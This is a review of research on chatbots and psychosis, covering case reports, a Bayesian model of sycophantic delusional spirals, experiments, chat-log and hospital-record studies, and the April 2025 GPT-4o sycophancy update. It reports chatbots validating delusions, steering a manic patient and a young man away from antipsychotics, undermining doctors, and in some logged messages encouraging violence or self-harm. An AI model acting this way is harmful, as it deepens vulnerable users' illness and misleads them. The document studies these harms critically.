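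About a week after the event, he went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because of its link to AI. He had no hallucinations or confusion, and his blood tests were normal. The doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features, brought on by drugs.

He later gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that runs from after the drug use until he was in the emergency department. He began by asking how magic mushrooms could "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT stressed the benefits and gave only a brief caution. Its replies became more grandiose as his ideas did. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him that he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he was reaching a clarity comparable to AI's, it wrote that together they were "borderline cosmic".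 It also suggested how he could promote and brand his revelations.

ChatGPT played down the possibility that he was ill. When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This treated his question as evidence that he was well, although he was manic when he asked it. When he asked why he was in hospital, it wrote that other people could mistake an awakening for psychosis. This made it easier for him to dismiss the doctors' opinion as a failure to understand him.

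Some of ChatGPT's replies were cautious. It advised him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had shifted so much that reality felt "upgraded". Someone calmer might have taken this as a gentle correction, but he already thought his brain had been perfected and could just as easily have taken it as confirmation.

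The transcript clearly shows the man and ChatGPT creating content together. The man contributed the ideas that he had cracked a code and might have made a universe, and ChatGPT added levels of enlightenment, a place among artists and prophets, and a reason to distrust the hospital. It is less certain whether he came to believe these additions. Shah and Morrin note one overlap, in that he told the clinicians he was using technology as a mirror, which ChatGPT had insisted earlier. This is weak evidence, though, because he could have used the phrase first in another conversation.

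His refusal of treatment is the clearest sign of influence. Doctors in the emergency department prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements. He refused the drug. Mania often makes people refuse medication, so he might have refused it anyway, but he cited a chatbot's advice as his reason.

Shah and Morrin propose four ways the replies could have reinforced the patient's illness. The replies elaborated his grandiose beliefs, recast symptoms as an awakening, presented ChatGPT as a reliable authority, and gave practical guidance that fitted what he already thought. When he asked whether the answers were correct, ChatGPT told him they were correct for his situation and rested on neuroscience and lived experience. His own account supports the point about authority, since he had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years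 and had come to trust it as a source. He also remembers becoming attached to it and ignoring his family, friends and doctors.

Even so, Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The order of events supports this view, because the transcript begins after he had taken the drugs, so nothing in it could have led him to take them that night. Heavy psilocybin use and severe sleep loss can each cause such symptoms. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and had been bereaved a few years earlier.

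His recovery doesn't show what caused the episode. Over two weeks in hospital his sleep returned to normal, his grandiose ideas faded and his insight improved. But at about the same time he had stopped taking psychedelics, started olanzapine and lost access to ChatGPT, which the hospital had banned him from using. During a later stay in a private unit he refused olanzapine again and still improved. He now calls the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", which seems a fair list of the factors but doesn't indicate how much each contributed.

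He also gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. The comparison is informal, and the second model may have lacked the long conversation that preceded the prompt. If so, the missing conversation could explain the different responses as much as the change of model.

### Radio, television and the internet

New technologies have appeared in delusions for more than two centuries, and sceptics ask why chatbots should be any different. In 1919, a century after the air loom, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was producing their thoughts and movements. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* follows the pattern through later inventions. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of influence and control after radio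 and television arrived. At an American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had at least one involving technology, and the odds of such a delusion rose by about 15 per cent a year. Some patients have believed that their lives were being secretly filmed, and cited the film *The Truman Show*.

These figures show that the themes of delusions change with the culture, but not that radio or the internet caused anyone's illness. Similarly, a rise in delusions about AI would not show that chatbots caused them. Some patients had delusions about the internet despite having no experience of it or of computers, so a person can pick up a theme from general talk about a technology without using it.

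Co-creation is a claim about how a delusion develops, so counting the themes of delusions cannot test it. Soelberg's belief about his mother might appear in a hospital's records as an ordinary persecutory delusion with no mention of a chatbot, while a patient who has only read about chatbots in the newspaper might be recorded as a case of AI delusion. To count co-created delusions, a researcher would need the patients' conversations with chatbots.

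Carlbring and Andersson, who make the sceptical case in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, accept that interactivity may change the risk. Neither a radio nor the air loom can reply to a person. Augustin and colleagues leave open whether a delusion built by interacting with a technology involves a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one.

Even before chatbots, delusions could develop partly through use of the internet. In 2011 Israeli psychiatrists described three people with no psychiatric history who developed psychosis related to internet use. They had little experience with technology, and loneliness or a recent loss was common among them. People who believe that organised groups are stalking them have also posted videos of their evidence online, where others can watch and add to the theory. So other people can help to build a delusion too, but they have their own concerns and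 sometimes disagree or stop answering.

Nobody knows how the same person would have responded to a different reply. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails to shift it. If the worker's suspicion would have grown just as fast had the chatbot disagreed, its agreeable replies would have changed the story he told without making him more deluded.

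## Whether sycophancy causes delusions to grow

It is still unclear whether a chatbot's agreement makes a delusion grow or whether an emerging illness causes both the delusion and the heavy chatbot use. If the illness is the cause, a man who spends his nights talking to a chatbot might have become just as ill if he had spent them writing in notebooks.

The direct test would be to randomly assign people who are becoming deluded to an agreeable or a sceptical chatbot and see who gets worse. Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical. Researchers have instead built mathematical models, run experiments on ordinary opinions and studied chat logs. OpenAI also made ChatGPT much more agreeable for a few days in 2025, though not as an experiment.

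### A model of a rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their imagined user is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If even she becomes certain of something false, careless thinking isn't needed to explain why delusions grow.

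In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Vaccines are safe, but her prior belief (before any evidence) is 50 per cent for each possibility. The conversation runs in rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in about 70 per cent of rounds.
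2. The chatbot privately observes some relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. In the simulations there are two. It does not know whether vaccines are safe.
3. The chatbot selects one fact to report.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues define the degree of sycophancy, π, as the probability that a given reply is sycophantic, meaning that it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not it is true. Otherwise the reply is impartial and truthfully reports one of the facts, chosen at random. They estimate π at roughly 50 to 70 per cent for current models, based on SycEval, though this is a loose match because SycEval did not test how models select facts.

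The user updates her belief by this rule:

new belief in a claim ∝ old belief in it × probability of getting this reply if the claim were true

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The user then scales her two beliefs so that they add up to 100 per cent. The probability of getting a particular reply depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses it. A "naive" user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

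In this model, a delusional spiral is a conversation in which her confidence in the false claim rises over time. The spiral is catastrophic if she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the claim within 100 rounds. The chatbot supports whatever she said last and has no goal of persuading her that vaccines are dangerous, so any lasting false belief comes from the rounds building on one another.

### How true headlines can support a false belief

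In the simulation, every headline is either alarming or reassuring. Three in five would be alarming if vaccines were dangerous, but only two in five are, because vaccines are safe. An alarming headline therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

One day the user mentions doubts about the flu jab. Two true headlines that day report that a new study has found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child has had a severe allergic reaction to this year's jab. An impartial chatbot would be equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, even if its developers have barred it from saying anything false. The user's odds that vaccines are dangerous rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, so she is now 60 per cent sure that they are.

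When she says that vaccines are dangerous, this chatbot can support her unless both headlines are reassuring, which happens 3/5 × 3/5 = 36 per cent of the time, so she hears alarming news the other 64 per cent of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears alarming news only if both headlines are alarming, which happens 2/5 × 2/5 = 16 per cent of the time. The table shows how these chances combine as her confidence grows.

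| Alarming headlines heard, minus reassuring ones | Confidence that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next one is alarming (sycophantic but truthful) | Chance that the next one is alarming (impartial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

At first the sycophantic chatbot does no harm on average, because the user is as likely to say "safe" as "dangerous". Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the danger, however, the next headline is more likely to be alarming than reassuring, and her belief tends to keep rising. Three alarming headlines in a row at the start are enough to take her past this point, and this happens in about one conversation in eleven. With an impartial chatbot, her belief would usually fall back after the same start, because most of the later headlines would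 be reassuring.

### Simulation results and two possible remedies

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. They first let the sycophantic chatbot invent facts. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, spirals occurred in half of the conversations. In that case, the replies contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes sure of whichever opinion she stated first.

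They also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user thought. It misled some users too, but at every level it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. In the model, falsehoods therefore cause only part of the problem, and the rest comes from the way the chatbot's replies depend on what the user says.

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, for instance by making it cite sources. In the simulations, this reduced catastrophic spirals but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot can still mislead by leaving out true headlines, as in the worked example.

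The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues modelled an "informed" user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies but not how often it does so. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then revises this estimate along with her belief about vaccines. She spiralled much less often than the naive user. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, because she can't always tell whether a supportive reply is flattery or a sign that she is right. When most replies were sycophantic, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting them.

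Limiting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements made it more misleading to the informed user, probably because selected truths look more like honest reporting than inventions do. Chandra and colleagues compare this with the known result in economics that a prosecutor who chooses evidence strategically can win more convictions, even from a judge who knows the strategy. They add that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusional spirals continued.

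### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on the user treating each reply as fresh evidence, even though her own opinion helped to select it. It also depends on the chatbot being her only source. Chandra and colleagues do not simulate a user with other sources, but the effect of adding them can be estimated from their numbers. If the user reads one randomly chosen headline for every reply from the truthful sycophant, her false belief tends to grow only once she is about 92 per cent sure of it, instead of 71. If she reads two, her belief tends to move back towards the truth however sure she is. Within the model, then, a fairly small amount of contact with the outside world protects the user, which fits the isolation described in many of the press accounts.

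Few people start out thinking there is an even chance that they are a prophet or that their mother is a spy. Chandra and colleagues report that a user who initially leans towards the truth spirals less often, though the differences between the chatbots remain.

The largest gap between the model and psychiatry is in what counts as a delusion. The model's Bayesian user gives up a false belief when she hears enough evidence against it, but psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to such evidence. The model may describe Brooks quite well, since he dropped his discovery after Google's Gemini told him it was almost certainly false. It is less useful for explaining a patient who gets the same answer and concludes that Gemini is part of the plot. The model also leaves out sleep, mood and drugs.

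Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to people who treat the chatbot's replies as evidence. Someone who ignored chatbots completely would learn nothing from them, but also could not spiral into delusion by talking to them.

### Experiments on agreement and certainty

Experiments can test whether real people respond to selected evidence as the model predicts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". A chatbot then gave them more examples that all fitted the true rule. One version chose examples that also fitted the person's guess, such as 8, 10,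 12. Another chose examples that contradicted it, such as 2, 8, 14. A third gave random even numbers, and a fourth was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose.

People who saw examples that fitted their guess became 9.5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and those using the uninstructed GPT-5.1 became 5.4 points more confident. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people who saw examples that contradicted their guess and by 56.8 points among those who saw random numbers. The rule was found by 5.9 per cent of people using the uninstructed chatbot, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random numbers.

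Batista and Griffiths controlled which examples people saw, so their experiment is good evidence that true but selected examples can make people surer of a wrong answer. But the task took only about five minutes, and the stakes were low. Participants also had no reason to want their guess to be right, unlike someone who believes he has solved a major problem in physics.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on subjects that people do care about, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their view on a subject such as gun control and how certain they were of it. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable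 chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, which suggests that many people would not notice the sycophancy unaided.

Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more. In the number puzzle, too, the chatbot could make people more confident just by choosing which examples to show. A developer who removed a chatbot's praise but not its one-sided selection of information might therefore make it less pleasant without making it much less misleading. Praise could still matter indirectly by keeping people in the conversation longer.

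A chatbot's agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made them less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Some participants imagined themselves in a written story, while others discussed a conflict of their own (Scientific American, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

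All of these effects followed brief exchanges. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated use makes people more certain of their views, and found that it did not. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over that time, and the sycophantic group felt no more certain than the neutral group. Nor did they rate themselves more highly against the average person. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenging group, so being challenged may affect certainty more than being affirmed does.

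The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The small difference in satisfaction could matter to someone who needs friends to tell them that an idea sounds wrong.

This study is the best evidence against the idea that certainty simply builds up, though its conditions were much milder than those in the cases reported by the press. Participants had about ten conversations on everyday subjects such as habits and careers, and the chatbot remembered nothing from one to the next. Brooks, by contrast, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours about a single idea.

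### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues studied conversations in which people did report serious harm. Their logs cover 4,761 conversations from 19 users. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some users sent tens of thousands of messages within months. The team, which included a psychiatrist, developed 28 codes, or labels, for what a message contained, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient or an expression of suicidal thoughts.

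More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and more than 45 per cent of all messages showed signs of delusion. In 21.2 per cent of their messages, the chatbots implied they had feelings or were conscious. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5 per cent of their own messages.

The sycophancy figure is less damning than it sounds, because the most common kind was the "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to show understanding. Reflective summaries made up 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages. Therapists use them too, and a chatbot might use them just as often with someone planning a holiday. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, and they left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They stress that their codes describe these conversations and cannot be used to tell delusional conversations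 from others.

Some of the chatbots' replies were dangerous whether or not chatbots make delusions grow. The chatbots handled talk of violence particularly badly. When users expressed violent thoughts, which they did in 82 messages, the chatbot discouraged violence 16.7 per cent of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 33.3 per cent of the time. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. After the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed to outside help 56.4 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9 per cent of the time.

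Moore and colleagues looked for what preceded longer conversations by counting how many messages followed each one, adjusting for its position in the conversation. Romantic interest had the strongest link, but conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, exaggerated its abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance. The finding about exaggerated abilities is shaky, because the language model that coded the messages agreed with human readers on this code little more than chance would predict (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

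Augustin and colleagues cite the logs as support for their amplification spiral. Sycophancy and delusional content do appear together in the same logged conversations, often for a long time, but an emerging illness could also produce this pattern.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Moore and colleagues looked only at people who had come to harm, so their figures don't measure how common such conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models rate and summarise the conversations instead of reading them directly.

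Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation for "reality distortion potential", the risk that it would leave the user with a false picture of the world. The risk was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. The rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent, which counted people with possible signs of illness rather than conversations. The "severe" rating also covered fabricated information as well as confirmation of delusional beliefs.

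In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, either saying so or acting on it. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The figure is probably an underestimate, since people do not always return to tell a chatbot what they did.

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations with a moderate or severe risk and found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, while outright invention was rare. In one group of severe cases, Claude answered suspicions of surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Most of these conversations escalated as users sought validation and built on it, and few users tested their beliefs against reality.

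This fits the theory that agreement strengthens a false belief, and it comes from a much broader sample than the 19 logs. But Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation on its own, so they could not tell whether a user had held a belief for ten years or gave it up the next day. They also found that distorted beliefs and actions were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, for instance because they were in a crisis. Both explanations predict this, since a crisis could make someone easier to mislead or could be the start of the illness.

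In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Training a chatbot on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o trained with an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and it released the update because a small group of trial users liked it.

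The update reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI later wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also mentions reports that the update supported delusions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

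GPT-4o itself lasted much longer. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that its successor, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic in simulated conversations. But *DelusionEval* found in August 2026 that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals.

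The faulty update cannot explain the best-known cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn it when Torres and Brooks began, in May, the conversations that led to their delusions. If sycophancy contributed to those delusions, it was the ordinary sycophancy of the version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

The episode could still have helped to test the causal claim. The chatbot's agreeableness changed suddenly for everyone at once, so users' emerging illness could not have caused the change. If agreement makes delusions grow, OpenAI's records might show that users who were already writing about delusional ideas became surer of them between 25 and 28 April, and less sure afterwards. OpenAI has the messages, but its published account does not include this comparison. The trial before launch was another opportunity, because OpenAI could compare people using the old and new versions at the same time.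 The company measured whether they liked the model and how they used it. The trial was probably too small to detect anything as rare as psychosis, but OpenAI could also have measured whether people became more certain of what they told the chatbot.

### What each design can show about cause

These studies can show that chatbots validate delusions, and how, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. If the rival explanation were right and chatbots never made a delusion grow, the 19 chat logs would still look much the same, because an agreeable chatbot would go along with whatever an ill user wrote. The Claude conversations would still escalate too.

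Chandra and colleagues' result would also stand, because it concerns a simulated user. Their model is a counterexample to the claim that agreement alone could not mislead a sensible person. Sycophancy does cause false certainty in the simulations, since the researchers changed nothing else, but the simulations don't measure how much it contributes in a real person who also sleeps badly and has a family history of mania.

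Only the experiments establish cause in real people, because they assigned people to chatbots at random. They show that selected facts can make someone surer of a political opinion or a wrong guess about numbers. For this effect to lead to delusions, it would have to accumulate, which it did not do in the one experiment that lasted three weeks. It would also have to produce a belief that survives contrary evidence, which none of the experiments tested.

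The two explanations could both be right if a chatbot's agreement mainly strengthens the beliefs of people who are already becoming ill. Experiments on the general public would then find only a small average effect, because few participants would be in that group, and the average would understate the danger to those who were.

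## Existing vulnerability or new illness

If chatbots mainly strengthen the beliefs of people who are already becoming ill, it is important to identify those people, but doing so is hard. In news stories, "no history of mental illness" usually means that the person had never received a diagnosis. A person can be vulnerable to psychosis for years without one, and may never become psychotic.

### What makes a person vulnerable

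A vulnerability is anything that makes a person more likely to experience psychosis. The clearest example is a past episode of psychosis or mania. Having a parent or sibling with such an illness also raises the risk, as do severe sleep loss and drugs such as cannabis and amphetamines. Some people have attenuated symptoms, which are weaker forms of psychotic symptoms. A woman with an attenuated persecutory idea may often suspect that her neighbours are watching her but still be able to laugh about it.

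*You're Not Crazy*, the 2025 case report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, lists several of these factors that a doctor may find only by taking a careful history. They include undiagnosed mood disorders, recent trauma, caffeine, prescribed stimulants, belief in the paranormal, and a tendency to be impressed by statements that sound profound but mean nothing. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues add social isolation and compulsive internet use, and mention early cases in people taking dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease. They caution that these patterns probably also reflect who spends the most time online.

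Almost everyone has slept badly, suffered a shock or held an odd belief at some time. If any of these counts as a vulnerability, the claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people becomes impossible to disprove. The claim is more informative if "vulnerable" covers only factors that substantially raise the risk and were present before the heavy chatbot use began.

The timing of risk factors matters because chatbot use can create some of them. Psychiatrists often explain psychosis with a diathesis-stress model, in which a lasting predisposition combines with stress to produce illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* applies this model and suggests that chatbots may add to the stress, since they are available all night and can replace human company. If a man loses sleep because he talks to a chatbot at night, a doctor who records only "insomnia" as his risk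 factor will miss the chatbot's role.

A vulnerability does not prove that someone would have become ill anyway. Most people who have a parent with bipolar disorder never develop it. If a chatbot triggered mania in one of them, it might have caused an episode that would otherwise never have happened, or brought one forward by several years. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American that AI can start the downward spiral but "does not make the biological conditions for someone to be prone to delusions". On this view, a chatbot could cause illness in someone who was already vulnerable.

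### People in the early stages of psychosis

Morrin and colleagues do not rule out de novo psychosis, but in their conference abstract they describe conversations that "appear to amplify psychotic thinking", which implies that some of that thinking was already there.

Ragy Girgis, a professor of psychiatry at Columbia University, describes two groups at risk in ReachMD's *Digital Danger*, an interview for clinicians. People who already have a psychotic disorder may stop their medication because a chatbot encourages them to. Girgis thinks this is probably the most common form of "AI psychosis", and compares it to patients reading online that they don't need their drugs, which has happened for decades. The newer form affects people who have an unusual idea but are not fully convinced of it. Someone might be 20 per cent sure of being persecuted, and a chatbot's agreement might raise this to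 30 per cent, or eventually to 95.

Girgis puts the decisive moment between 99 and 100 per cent conviction, when he says a psychotic disorder becomes "syndromal, fulminant, and irreversible". These percentages can only be illustrative, because no clinician can measure conviction so precisely. "Irreversible" is also too strong for many of the reported cases, since Dennis Biesma and others did stop believing. But Girgis's account explains how a person already on the way to psychosis could truthfully report no psychiatric history, because people seldom see a doctor about a suspicion they only half believe.

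A survey suggests that people with possible early symptoms of psychosis use generative AI more intensively than others. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports on 952 responses from Americans aged 18 to 25, who were surveyed in July 2025 through a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents completed a 21-item questionnaire about possible early symptoms and how distressing they were, and 267 (28 per cent) scored high enough to count as being at elevated risk. These people were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI, but their odds of using it intensively, for example several times a day, were about 1.7 to 2.6 times as high. They were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Between 13 and 31 per cent of the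 elevated-risk group, depending on the question, reported experiences with AI that resembled delusions or could help to maintain delusions.

The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the symptoms led to the heavy use or the other way round. A high score on the questionnaire is a reason for a clinical interview, not a diagnosis, and 28 per cent is many times the share of young adults who will ever develop a psychotic disorder.

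*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that early symptoms of schizophrenia and related disorders tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI the most. Some young people would therefore become psychotic during a period of heavy chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect on them.

### The Vanderbilt patients

Hospital records can show how often clinicians see such patients. According to Psychiatric News, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center began a study after seeing more patients arrive with delusions related to AI. For the study, Bergson and colleagues searched notes written between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's public launch, and 15 April 2026 for keywords related to AI. They started with 578,058 records from 215,712 people who had received mental health care, and kept only patients with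 a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

The table compares the 28 patients whose chatbot use had made psychosis worse with the other two groups. The raters agreed on the grouping in 86.1 per cent of cases, and a third researcher settled the rest.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | AI in a delusion, no documented use | Neutral use |
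|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 22 (79%) | 16 (94%) |

Patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis were much more likely to be in a first psychotic episode than patients in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. This supports Girgis's concern about people whose convictions are still forming, but not his impression that patients with an established disorder are the most common cases.

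Clinicians' note-taking could also have produced some of the difference. When a young man has a first episode of psychosis, doctors ask what changed in the preceding months, and his parents may well mention the chatbot. A remark about using ChatGPT for recipes is more likely to come up in a routine appointment with a long-term patient. Age may matter too, since younger people are more likely both to use chatbots heavily and to be in a first episode.

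Patients in a first psychotic episode may already have had psychiatric treatment. Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and only 11 were not in a first episode. At least 13 of those in a first episode had therefore had outpatient treatment, perhaps for depression or anxiety. The published figures don't include dates, so for some of them treatment may have begun only after the psychosis did.

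Bergson and colleagues then classified the chatbot's part in each case using the four roles from Torous's typology. They counted 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and no coauthors, and one case fitted none of the roles. Only ten patients were outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the 17 in a first episode must have been in it. The raters thought the chatbot had worsened symptoms that these patients already had, although the patients had never sought help for psychosis before. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes AI in the amplifier cases as having "exacerbated an existing condition". The journal article refers instead to "emerging or pre-existing symptoms", which describes first-episode patients better.

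The three catalyst cases come closest to de novo psychosis, but they are weak evidence for it. The raters had to infer the chatbot's role from notes other clinicians had written for other purposes, and nobody has validated the rating system clinically. If a note mentions no earlier symptoms, the patient may have had none, or nobody may have asked.

The timing of the cases is just as hard to interpret. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 entered the notes after GPT-4o was released in May 2024, which coincides with that model's documented sycophancy. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and ChatGPT had many more users by then, so most of the cases would probably have appeared after that date whichever model people were using.

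The 28 patients make up 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 people who received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. This understates how often the problem occurs among people with psychosis, because the total includes patients without it. Bergson and colleagues do not report how many had a psychotic disorder, so readers cannot calculate the rate for that group.

### The Danish patients and the question nobody asked

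Three Danish researchers, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Østergaard, had already searched the psychiatric records of a whole region. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, according to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026). The researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "ChatJPT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements and concluded that 38 patients had apparently come to harm.

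Delusions were the most common problem, recorded in 11 patients. Six patients had suicidal thoughts, had harmed themselves or had asked about ways to do so, and five had eating disorders and used chatbots to fixate on calories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The Danish team looked at every diagnosis, so it could find harms that the Vanderbilt study excluded.

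Doctors in these services did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and they probably missed much of their patients' chatbot use. Only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, whereas *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 per cent of people used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys questioned the general public or chatbot users rather than psychiatric patients, and many of the Danish notes date from a time when fewer people used ChatGPT. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

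In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded, but so did much harmless and helpful use. Patients are also more likely to mention a chatbot, and doctors to record it, when something has gone wrong. If doctors asked everyone about chatbots, they would find more harm, but it might be a smaller proportion of all use. Notes about possible harm became more frequent over time, which Østergaard partly attributes to greater awareness among staff.

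Even a patient under close care may not mention a chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man in a programme for first-episode psychosis. He believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving them. He had hardly improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A peer-support worker who had won his trust then confirmed that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His long evenings with the chatbot seem to have begun after his diagnosis, so it probably did not cause his psychosis. But without this information, his doctors might have concluded that the drug did not work.

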